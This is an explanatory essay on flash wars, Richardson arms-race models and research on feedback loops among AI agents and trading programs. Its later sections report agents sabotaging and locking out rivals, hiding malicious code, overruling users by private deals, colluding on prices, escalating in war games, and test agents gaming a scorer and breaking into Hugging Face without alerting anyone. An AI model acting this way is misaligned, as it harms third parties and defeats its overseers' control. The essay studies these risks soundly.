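An army that reacts more slowly than its enemy may lose its radars or ships before it has fired a shot. This gives it a much stronger reason to hand decisions to fast machines than a trader has, since a slow trader loses only money. The best-known argument that this will end badly comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without human approval.

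### The flash-war argument

Scharre worries about a "flash war", in which automated weapons react to one another so quickly that the fighting grows before people can stop it. The name comes from the Flash Crash. Scharre made the argument briefly in a 2018 Carnegie Council talk, *Army of None*, and more fully in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours.

In this argument, a military whose weapons fire on their own can react faster than one whose weapons wait for an officer, so the slower side feels pressure to automate too. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, asked how the US should respond if its competitors went "to Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster. Each side may automate just because it expects the other to, even if neither thinks automation is wise.

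The two sides' systems then interact in ways that nobody could test beforehand. An army can test its weapons against its own forces and its best guess about the enemy's, but not against the enemy's actual software. Even if each army found its own system quite restrained in every exercise, the two systems together could still escalate, because the loop gain depends on both.

Finally, exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast, but in war there is "no referee to call time-out". Scharre drew the same contrast in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018).

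Scharre cites a real incident in the South China Sea, where a Chinese crew seized a US underwater drone. China blamed a low-ranking person and returned the drone. If both sides had sent robots, and the American one had been programmed to shoot anything that grabbed it, the two might have fired on each other. Scharre is not confident that an AI system could follow a vague order to defend a ship without starting a war, as a human officer can.

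In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton argue that keeping a person in the loop may only delay escalation, unless every side has a way to halt it. They imagine an AI system that warns of Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land between Belarus and Kaliningrad, and offers the commander several responses. With minutes to decide and no way to check, the commander picks one, remaining formally in charge but contributing little except a delay.

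They propose an international treaty that would require a circuit breaker in all such systems. The circuit breaker would scale back attacks on every side when some measure of escalation, such as the number of combatants or fronts, rose too quickly. They admit that an aggressor might find ways to advance without triggering it.

Stopping is a safer default for automated weapons than for trading programs, which limits the comparison between war and markets. In the Flash Crash, many trading programs stopped when prices moved too far, and their absence made the fall steeper. A weapon that stops under uncertainty holds its fire, which usually reduces tension. This advantage depends on whether a side can safely hold fire while the other is still shooting.

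### Military policy in 2025 and 2026

US policy now strongly emphasizes speed. An executive order of January 2025 made American dominance in AI a national goal. On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, told its leaders in a memo that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law, and the memo lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers". The department's Agent Network project will develop AI agents for tasks ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

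Secretary of War Pete Hegseth repeated the point in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He said that barriers in testing now count as operational risks.

Most of this concerns how fast the military adopts AI, and the memo does not order weapons to fire without approval. But it supports the first step of Scharre's argument, because it cites rivals to justify the hurry. It also makes the testing problem worse, since 30 days is not long to learn how a new model behaves even on its own. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre approved of the focus on speed but wrote that work to ensure systems behave as intended needs to catch up.

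Rival states have agreed on very little about military AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should control nuclear weapons, and that sixty countries have endorsed a US-led declaration on responsible military AI. But CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the US, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign the joint declaration at the latest international summit on military AI, in Spain.

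Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea, through which militaries would share information about the systems they deploy. Sharing this information could ease the testing problem a little. Militaries would not hand over their code, but they might tell rivals what their robots will treat as an attack.

### Richardson's equations

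Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and began trying to describe the causes of war in equations. In the version that Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains, *x* and *y* are the levels of arms of two countries:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two levels change. *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, *a* and *b* measure how strongly the cost or fatigue of its own arms holds it back, and *g* and *h* measure its standing grievances. Richardson said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", so they arguably fit simple automated agents better than governments.

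If *y* stayed fixed, *x* would settle at (*ky* + *g*)/*a*, so one more unit of *y* eventually adds *k*/*a* units to *x*. Likewise, one more unit of *x* eventually adds *l*/*b* units to *y*. The loop gain is the product of these, *kl*/(*ab*). When *ab* exceeds *kl*, the gain is below 1 and the race levels off.

Take *a* = *b* = 1 and *g* = *h* = 1. If *k* = *l* = 0.9, the gain is 0.81. The formula in *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, gives the level at which *x* comes to rest as (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*), which is 1.9/0.19, or 10. By symmetry, *y* comes to rest there too. If *k* = *l* = 1.1, the gain is 1.21 and the formula gives −10, which the two countries can never reach because they start at zero and only climb. Each country's arms follow 10(1 − e^(−0.1*t*)) in the first case and 10(e^(0.1*t*) − 1) in the second:

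| Time | Arms of each side, k = l = 0.9 | Arms of each side, k = l = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 64 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 191 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

At time 1, an observer could hardly tell which race was which.

A runaway race can start without any grievance. If *k* and *l* stay at 1.1 but both countries are content, with *g* = *h* = −1, the resting level is now +10, and it is a tipping point. If both start at 9, they disarm completely in about 23 units of time. If both start at 11, they reach 20 in the same time and keep going. A false alarm that pushed them from 9 to 11 would therefore start an accidental conflict, a race that neither wanted. Richardson suspected that much of what people call aggression is defensiveness, meaning a high *k* or *l*.

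Richardson tested the model on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The amount above £195 million roughly doubled every year, from about £4 million to £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million. This fits the equations very well, but the fit rests on only four yearly increases. Smith notes that pressures inside each country could produce the same growth, and that later studies of military spending found only limited support for the model. India and Pakistan seemed to follow it from 1962 until about the time both became nuclear powers.

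*The Vietnam War as a Richardson Process* (Lowe and Alcock, 1969) applied Richardson's equations to fighting itself, with casualties in place of arms spending, and reported that the escalation in Vietnam matched them. The usual version of the equations doesn't include the decision to use force, so it is much more useful for working out how a loop behaves than for predicting a war.

### What speed changes in the model

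Suppose automation makes everything happen ten times as fast. That multiplies the right-hand side of both equations by ten, so *ab* and *kl* each become a hundred times larger, and whichever was larger remains so. A race that levelled off at 10 still levels off there, and a runaway race follows the same path in a tenth of the time. As with pricing programs that check each other more often, speed alone does not create the runaway, but it leaves people less time to end it.

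But automation is unlikely to speed everything up equally. Richardson's restraint comes from cost and weariness, which work through budgets and politics, and programs do not get weary. If automation raised *k* and *l* from 0.9 to 1.1 and left *a* and *b* unchanged, the two countries would move from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one. RAND, a US research institute, gave some reason to expect this in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), which judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals countries send each other, especially signals that a country wants to de-escalate.

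The model also bears on the claim about a person in the loop. Suppose one side's commander takes one unit of time to approve each response to the rival's arms, and always approves. With *k* = *l* = 1.1, arms eventually double every 10.7 units instead of every 6.9. The approval step delays escalation, as Brown, Gould and Hamilton expect.

But if the commander refuses enough responses to cut *k* from 1.1 to 0.5, *kl* falls to 0.55 and the race levels off, even though the rival reacts as strongly as before. One side can therefore end the loop alone, but its arms settle at 3.3 and the rival's at 4.7, and a commander in a crisis may not dare to accept that disadvantage. The claim holds for a person who approves whatever the system proposes, but not for one who is able and willing to refuse.

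### Delays and unequal speeds

Delays can make a race unstable even when *ab* exceeds *kl*. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) studies a version in which each country responds to both sides' arms as they were some time ago. With *a* = *b* = 1 and *k* = *l* = 0.9, the paper's formula gives a stability limit of about 0.83 units of delay. With a longer delay, the two levels swing further and further from 10, one too high while the other is too low, because each side keeps correcting for a situation that has already changed.

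The instability here comes from delayed restraint. If only the news about the rival arrived late, and each side's restraint responded to its own current level, no delay could destabilize a race in which *ab* exceeds *kl*.

This complicates the result about speed. If both sides react ten times as fast, the longest safe delay shrinks to 0.083, so a delay of half a unit, which was harmless before, is now six times too long. Faster reactions leave the outcome unchanged only if the delays shrink by the same factor, and some may not. For example, software can order an attack in milliseconds, but finding out that the target was a fishing boat still takes as long as before.

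Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond a certain reaction time peace is impossible, even if both sides want it. That goes further than their equations, which show arms levels swinging but not when a swing becomes a war. In their more realistic version, the swings can settle into a lasting cycle if hostility tapers off as arsenals grow, but if hostility accelerates, even a small shock can throw the system out of control.

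Without delays, making only one side ten times as fast also leaves the outcome unchanged, because it multiplies both *ab* and *kl* by ten. The slower side also limits the pace of escalation. In the runaway example, arms double every 6.9 time units at the original speeds, every 3.7 if one side becomes ten times as fast, and every 0.7 if both do. This gives both sides more time, but the slower side is more likely to lose if fighting starts, so it will want to catch up. With delays, one fast side is enough to cut the longest safe delay in the earlier example from 0.83 to 0.15.

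### Slow forces, cautious commanders and frightened people

Tanks and ships move much more slowly than the orders sent to them. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs 36 minutes to cover 60 kilometres. A missile can only be fired once, so stocks limit how far an automatic exchange can go. Scharre accepts that these limits matter, and told the Carnegie Council audience that a physical flash war is "probably not that plausible". He worries more about cyberspace, where programs can interact in milliseconds. A nuclear alert falls between the two, because leaders may have only minutes to respond to a warning. Even a short exchange between robots could matter if people then decided to continue it.

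Commanders also have their own reasons to keep control. In the 1990s the US Navy retired an anti-ship missile that could search for targets beyond the horizon. People familiar with it told Scharre that there was little point in firing an expensive missile without knowing where the enemy's ships were. Later the Navy shelved the X-47B, an experimental stealth drone that could land on an aircraft carrier by itself, because Navy pilots did not want it. After Patriot air defences shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the US military effectively stopped using Patriots for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

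Horowitz agrees that militaries are often conservative about new technology, and adds that a nuclear power has less reason to take risks with AI if it is confident that its weapons would survive a first strike. This suggests that the countries without that confidence are the most worrying. Horowitz's argument is a good objection to the idea that militaries will automate everything they can. It is a weaker answer to Work's question, because a cautious commander may still automate if a rival has done so.

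A third objection is that machines may make fewer mistakes than frightened people. Scharre grants that AI could give leaders better information and more time to think in a nuclear alert. The usual counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system showed five incoming American missiles. Petrov knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more than five, so he correctly reported a malfunction.

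Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at about 50/50, so the story is hardly proof that people are reliable. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that today's language models know the kind of context Petrov used, and that developers can train them to be cautious. Horowitz worries that developers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks, for lack of real ones, and that the officers watching it might trust it too much to dismiss a false alarm, as Petrov did.

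With fewer mistakes, fewer loops would start, but the error rate does not determine how a loop develops once it has started. In a runaway loop that grows as fast as the one in the table, an error a tenth of the size reaches the same level only about 23 units of time later. The flash-war argument depends mainly on how strongly two machines react to each other, which is a separate question from how reliable each one is.

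### Has it ever happened?

There is no publicly documented case of two autonomous weapons escalating against each other. Horowitz writes that the evidence needed to judge AI's effect on stability between nuclear powers does not exist yet.

None of the accidents that Scharre cites involved a feedback loop, because no opposing weapon responded. The Patriots shot down aircraft from their own side. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon aimed at Iranian centrifuges, turned up in 2010 on computers in 150 countries, though its safeguards kept it from doing damage there. NotPetya, a Russian program aimed at Ukraine in 2017, had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion of damage worldwide.

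This is weak evidence that such loops are unlikely, because they have had few chances to form. At least 30 countries have air defences that can fire automatically, but they have seldom used them that way in war. When Scharre spoke to 80,000 Hours, people were still steering most drones in Ukraine by remote control. That may not last, since Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Transforming Conflict and Peace* describes the war as a testing ground in a race towards full autonomy.

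Machines have fought machines in contests. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, programs looked for security flaws, repaired those in their own systems and attacked those in their opponents'. At the Naval Postgraduate School in California, researchers had two swarms of ten small drones fight each other. A contest has organisers who can end it, but Scharre says a war does not.

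The closest thing to direct evidence is a RAND wargame with human players, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. (Wargames played by language models are a different kind of evidence, because they concern what the models have learned to do.) One game proves little, since its result depends on how the designers thought such systems would behave. But the players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve, which Richardson's equations leave out. If real leaders did the same, they could loosen their control over the machines at the worst point in a crisis.

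## What language-model agents do when they react to one another

The flash-war argument assumes that two machines reacting to each other will keep responding until someone stops them. Language-model agents can describe their situation, so researchers can check whether they notice a loop and whether they leave it. The evidence is recent, and most of it comes from tests designed to cause trouble.

### Loops that researchers provoked

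In early 2026 twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, a memory it could edit, and access to Discord, a chat service where it could talk to people and other agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to such tools.

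The idea of testing for loops came from a false alarm. Some agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. In fact, a person had been intervening every few messages to keep them writing. The researchers then tried four ways to produce a real loop.

A researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked at longer and longer intervals for about three minutes, then stopped.

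Next, the researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch that same file for signs that it was out of date, so every check would change the file. Ash handed the job to two background programs that had no stopping point and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to shut down. It left the two programs running anyway and offered to build a larger version.

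In the third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare it with the supposed copy's. Ash worked out exactly what had gone wrong but did nothing about it. After about six minutes, Flux cleared up the confusion by itself and ended the conversation.

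The fourth attempt produced the long loop. The researcher told both agents to answer every message from the other with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. During that time they designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a scheduled task that would check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

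Ash and Flux stopped by themselves only when their task had a natural end. In the fourth attempt, leaving the loop would have meant disobeying an instruction, so the fact that it lasted nine days is weak evidence that the agents could not recognise a loop. The loop was also mild, because each message prompted one reply. This makes the loop gain about 1, as it was for Wikipedia's bots. At $10 per million tokens, the whole exchange would have cost 60 cents.

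Because the researchers set out to cause loops, their study shows that loops can happen but not how often. These agents rarely acted without a prompt from a person, partly because their scheduling features were faulty, so they had few chances to start a loop themselves. Ash and Flux both ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. None of the four attempts involved either of the two agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

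Another episode in the same study shows that an agent may be unable to leave a conversation even when it tries. Ash had published a document naming six researchers without their consent, and one of them responded by demanding bigger and bigger concessions. Ash eventually agreed to leave the chat server. It announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but answered again each time someone new addressed it, because its software gave it no way to block incoming messages. Shapira and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed in this situation.

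### Loops in ordinary use

There is little evidence for the best-known story of an expensive loop between language-model agents. According to ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), a company had four agents researching market data, and two of them spent eleven days asking each other for help and clarification, running up a $47,000 bill.

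The story seems to rest on one person's account. *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* (Rapidflow Automation) names an engineer, Teja Kusireddy, and *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* (Anhaia) traces the story to a Medium post. ZenML warns that the account also promotes a product for preventing such failures. The account's four weekly bills ($127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400) add up to $25,658, just over half of $47,000. Retellings differ on whether the team discovered the problem on a dashboard or on an invoice. Something like this may well have happened, but the $47,000 figure is unreliable.

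*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 language-model agent projects and reported 74 possible endless loops in 47 of them, or about 0.7% of projects. In one loop, a program would keep calling the model until it accepted the model's output, with no limit on attempts. That is a malfunction of a single system, but the scan also looked for loops between agents in the same project.

The low figure is only partly reassuring, because the scan could find only loops contained within a single project. It would have missed a loop between programs with different owners, like the one that drove up the fly textbook's price.

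### When agents agree too much

A feedback loop can amplify friendliness as well as hostility. Anthropic described an example in the 2025 system card, or technical report, for its model Claude Opus 4. When two copies of the model talked freely, they tended to move from philosophy to gratitude and mutual praise, and then to spiritual themes, with some conversations ending in little more than emoji.

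A plausible explanation is that the model answers warmth with slightly more warmth. A person would get bored or change the subject, but a second copy has the same tendency. The warmth therefore builds until neither copy can get any warmer. The two copies had no task to finish and lost nothing by drifting, so these conversations are weak evidence of what agents do when a loop causes them losses.

When agents agree with one another, it can cost other people money. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents with identical costs competed on price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

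Agents can also agree before they have shared what they know. In another Anthropic experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running Mythos 5, then one of Anthropic's newest models, chose correctly in about 85% of cases, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running the other models. Anthropic compares this to human discussions, in which people keep private information to themselves or stop pressing it once the others agree.

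### A turf war between coding agents

In the most direct test of escalation and exit, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model incompatible instructions. Each had to rewrite the same server program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic, which had seen similar behaviour in real use, let the agents work for four hours and ran the test 120 times with each model.

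All the models behaved badly. The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and sabotaged their rivals' work while protecting their own. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down competing ones, and disguised malicious code as the work of another agent. The attacks grew more aggressive over time, so this was real escalation, unlike the conversation between Ash and Flux.

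The models differed in how the fights ended. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended when one agent locked the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. In the successful runs, agents recognised that the others had conflicting orders and were not simply hostile. Many wrote notes apologising for their behaviour, removed their malicious code and asked a person to intervene.

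This is the best evidence so far that better judgement ends such loops. However, Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace, so the final count of truces leaves out some of the harm. An agent can reverse a lockout by restoring a rival's access to a test server, but it could not reverse a missile strike. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better coordinated, and can take forceful action more quickly.

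In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest over which programming language gave the fastest program. One agent, told to use Rust, looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and gave up their own tasks. That ended the fight, but the agents had overruled their users' instructions by a deal among themselves.

The test does not show how well these results would apply to agents from different companies, since copies of one model may predict and trust each other more easily than different models would. The newer models also differ from the older ones in their training, so the improvement may not come from capability alone.

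*SCARCE* (2026) offers some support from a milder setting, in which coding agents with private deadlines and budgets negotiated for time on a single shared computing resource. Some gave up an immediate advantage to keep an earlier deal. One wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." Such arrangements appeared mainly with recent leading models, and only when the agents could remember earlier rounds. Older and cheaper models relied on simple conventions, such as letting the shortest job go first, which can also prevent conflict.

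### War games

Models have shown much less restraint in games about war. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports 320 games played by four models, with 80 games of each version:

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Basic | 65% |
| Several rival powers | 81.3% |
| Players could communicate | 42.5% |
| Players knew the game would last exactly ten rounds | 100% |

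Knowing when the game would end may have led players to fight, through the same backward reasoning that kept O'Neill's players from bidding against each other in the dollar auction. In the last round, players have no future cooperation to protect, so each expects an attack. That gives them less reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start.

More capable models were not consistently more peaceful. GPT-5 went to war in 96.3% of its games, more than any other model, including the smaller GPT-5 Mini. The rules also affected how often a model went to war. A Claude Sonnet model never did so in the basic game, but it did in 30% of games with several powers and in every game with a known end.

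In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none made concessions or withdrew, even under severe pressure. They launched strategic nuclear attacks on rare occasions.

These models are older than the ones in Anthropic's turf war, and a model playing a national leader may be imitating the leaders in its training texts. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers check them against what is known about human reasoning. Still, the results contrast with the turf war, where the coding agents made peace once they saw the fight as a misunderstanding. Reaching that view is harder when the game presents the other side as an enemy from the start. The lower rate of war when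 players could communicate fits this explanation.

Competition may also change how agents treat others they meet later. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) assessed models' personality traits before and after competitive games. Ordinary agents picked up antisocial traits, more strongly after playing malicious opponents. An agent that carried those traits into later interactions might react more harshly to small provocations, which would raise the gain of any feedback loop it joined.

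### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest known case of language-model agents influencing one another involved cooperation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity exercises and meant to keep them apart. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible, and many of the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. In doing so, they found they could leave messages for one another.

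Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to try to learn how the exercises' automated scorer worked.

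Much of this looks like a crowd of similar agents with the same aim. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model. METR sorted the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, and some gave more than one. Getting information about the scorer or access to it was cited by 97 agents, while 25 cited an assignment or a share of the work from other agents, and 21 cited helping their peers or the group.

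These counts are rough. The investigators relied on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts and had no time to check the sorting in detail. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR worried that the model's summaries were too charitable.

The order of events suggests that the agents also drew one another into the attack. An agent that wanted to understand the scorer had no obvious reason to attack Hugging Face until others reported a way in. After one agent's breakthrough, the share of agents on the board taking part rose rapidly from about 20% to more than 90%. Each success attracted more agents, and some of these newcomers achieved the next success. This feedback loop slowed only when nearly every agent on the board had joined.

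Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the others. Recruiters pressed reluctant volunteers to keep their promises. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The record therefore supports both explanations. The agents started with the same aim, then led one another to pursue it in a particular way. If OpenAI had kept them apart, many would probably still have tried to cheat, but METR thinks even a very long-running agent could not have achieved some of the group's results alone.

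The attack was also pointless from the agents' point of view. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce answers that would have earned full marks. OpenAI had not set up any check on how the agents obtained their answers, but they believed that the scorer would examine this, so they did not rely on the method. They also passed this belief on to newcomers.

If OpenAI and Hugging Face are considered the parties, the break-in resembles an accidental conflict, since neither company wanted it and it harmed both. But the agents were trying to break in, whereas the programs that priced the textbook were not trying to reach an absurd price.

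A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but asked the board for consent first. It dropped the plan after another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). Posts on the board could therefore restrain agents as well as encourage them, but this was rare. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone.

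Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process shut them down. The attack ended the next day, when Hugging Face locked out the rest. The agents had not decided to stop, although one of the board's main organisers had already begun to lose interest because the break-in had revealed nothing useful about the exercises.

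## Whether agents built alike amplify a shock together

The agents in the Hugging Face attack, mostly copies of one model, drew one another in through a message board. Trading agents can form a feedback loop without messaging or watching one another, because they all see the same price. As with stop orders, one agent's sale can lower that price enough to trigger the next sale.

### Three investors and one price

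Suppose a share costs $100 and three investors each have a program that sells their whole holding once the price falls to a set limit. Each sale lowers the price by $2. If all three limits are $95 and bad news lowers the price by $5, all three programs sell, which lowers it by another $6 to $89.

If the limits are $95, $92 and $89 instead, the same news sets off only one sale, because the price drops to $93, which is above the next limit.

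The limits have to be far enough apart to keep one sale from triggering the next. With limits of $95, $94 and $93, the first sale takes the price to $93, the other two programs sell, and the price ends at $89 again. The loop gain is roughly the effect of one sale divided by the gap between limits, so it is about ⅔ when the limits are $3 apart and about 2 when they are $1 apart. Even well-spaced limits don't help against a big enough shock. If the news takes the price to $90, it ends at $84 whether the limits are all $95 or $3 apart. Spacing also means that investors with lower limits take a bigger loss before they sell.

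*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) simulated 400 agents trading one stock. When every agent had an order to sell at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. When the 3% limit made agents stop trading instead, they added little or nothing to falls that had started elsewhere.

### Why agents might act in unison

In *Agents of change* (2026), a June speech to central bankers, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers". She added that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. She did not say what would make the agents respond alike. The Bank is helping to investigate that through BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which will observe language models managing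 portfolios in a simulated market.

A common worry is that most agents will run on a few underlying models. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites figures that put one provider's share of the world's chatbot use at 80.5% in September 2026. Reid and colleagues write that on the open internet no company can check whether the agents it meets share a model.

Agents that run on different models can still act in unison if they share a goal. Shopping agents looking for the cheapest insurance policy will all pick the same one, whichever model they run on, and so switch insurer all at once. Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its purchase. This would give the insurer time to react, but if every agent waited equally long, the purchases would still arrive all at once. Varying the length of the delay would spread them out.

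Some evidence suggests that better models also make more similar decisions. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They set aside the part of each model's trades that responded to a gap between a share's price and its value, and compared the rest. The higher two models scored on general ability, the more similar their remaining trades were. Whether the two came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging across any number of models could remove only about half of a single model's variation, because the other half was common to all of them. The sample is small, though, since seven models make only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them.

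Agents that think alike can also make prices more accurate. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues replaced traders who bought and sold at random with copies of a language model, and the price followed the share's true value more closely. They then showed every agent commentary claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. This time, pricing errors grew as language models replaced more of the random traders, reaching five to seven times those in a market of only random traders. The commentary included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the experiment tested shared misinformation rather than panic.

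### Kohli's simulated market

Kohli, an independent researcher, used a simulated market to test whether agents that manage people's savings would deepen market falls, and whether shared models would be the cause. The market contains the shares of 20 large US companies. Kohli sampled their underlying daily returns from real returns between 1990 and 2022, in blocks of about 20 days to preserve calm and turbulent spells. The agents' trades then push prices away from this underlying path. As in real markets, an order four times as large moves the price only about twice as much.

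A few thousand simulated clients each have an agent, and in the main version the clients together own 5% of the market. An agent's share preferences come partly from its underlying model, so agents that use the same model tend to favour the same shares. The agents follow fixed rules to control risk. Half of them cut their holdings when recent price swings get larger, and 30% halve their holdings when a portfolio is 15% below its peak. The agents check these rules daily and trade at once. Clients also consult their agents more often after big market moves, which leads to more trading.

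Kohli compared these agents with an older kind of automated adviser that uses the same opinions but reviews each client only once every 21 trading days, with different clients on different days. The main measure is the extra market fall over five days caused by the agents' own trading, at the level exceeded in only the worst 1% of cases. It was 1.41% in the main version, and ranged from 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market to 2.16% when they held 15%.

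With continuously acting agents, it was 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as with periodic advice. These ratios are rough. At a 5% market share, the ratio was 1.82, give or take 0.79, from three pairs of runs, so its low end of 1.03 is close to no difference.

When all agents used the same model provider, the added fall was about the same as when their opinions were independent, or slightly smaller. An agent that rates one share highly mostly sells others to buy it, so shared opinions cause crowding in particular shares but little selling across the whole market. The whole market fell when many agents' risk rules required them to sell at the same time.

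Kohli then tried several remedies on identical simulated histories:

| Change | Effect on the added fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | No measurable effect |
| Opinions tailored much more to each client | +6% |
| Trades staged over five days | −24% |
| A limit on the agents' trading once it passes 20% of daily volume | −35% |
| Varied settings for the risk rules | −52% |
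| Staged trades, the limit and varied settings together | −63% |

Once Kohli had also staged the trades and varied the settings, the limit rarely took effect. Together, these measures had no measurable cost for clients.

The best remedy depends on the rule the agents follow. Varying their settings cut the added fall by 65% when every agent reacted to price swings, but had no clear effect when every agent reacted to losses. The clients' different portfolios already made them reach a 15% loss at different points, much like the three investors with well-spaced limits. Staging the trades helped more under the loss rule, cutting the added fall by 34%.

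### A crowd more than a loop

Most of the selling in Kohli's model seems to come from agents reacting to the same market turbulence, and only a little from feedback. In one version, Kohli made price changes proportional to order size, gave every agent risk rules and raised the agents' market share to 20%. The added fall reached 10.5%, but the estimated loop gain was only 0.06, which would make a disturbance about 6% larger. The estimate covers only reactions to the previous day's return and averages over the whole run, so it could miss a stronger loop during a crash.

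A runaway loop appeared in one variant, where other traders withdrew much more sharply under stress. The agents' effect on prices grew without limit in one of three runs, but in none of the three when Kohli applied the combined remedy.

### What Kohli measured and what Kohli assumed

The underlying returns, the providers' market shares and the similarity between models' opinions all come from real data, the last from Ross and colleagues. But nobody yet has good data on how such agents trade in large numbers, so Kohli had to choose how much of the market they manage, how many follow each risk rule and how quickly they act.

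Some results follow almost directly from these choices. The added fall grows roughly with the square root of the agents' market share because Kohli made prices respond to orders that way. The result about concentration depends on how each agent is designed. The underlying model chooses which stocks to prefer, but fixed rules, the same for every provider, determine when to cut risk, so a shared model has few ways to cause a general sell-off.

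Agents built alike can amplify a shock together if their shared provider is wrong about everything at once. When Kohli made one provider's agents wrongly pessimistic, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents, but by only 0.19% if it served 10%. Diversity among providers therefore helps protect the market against one provider's mistake.

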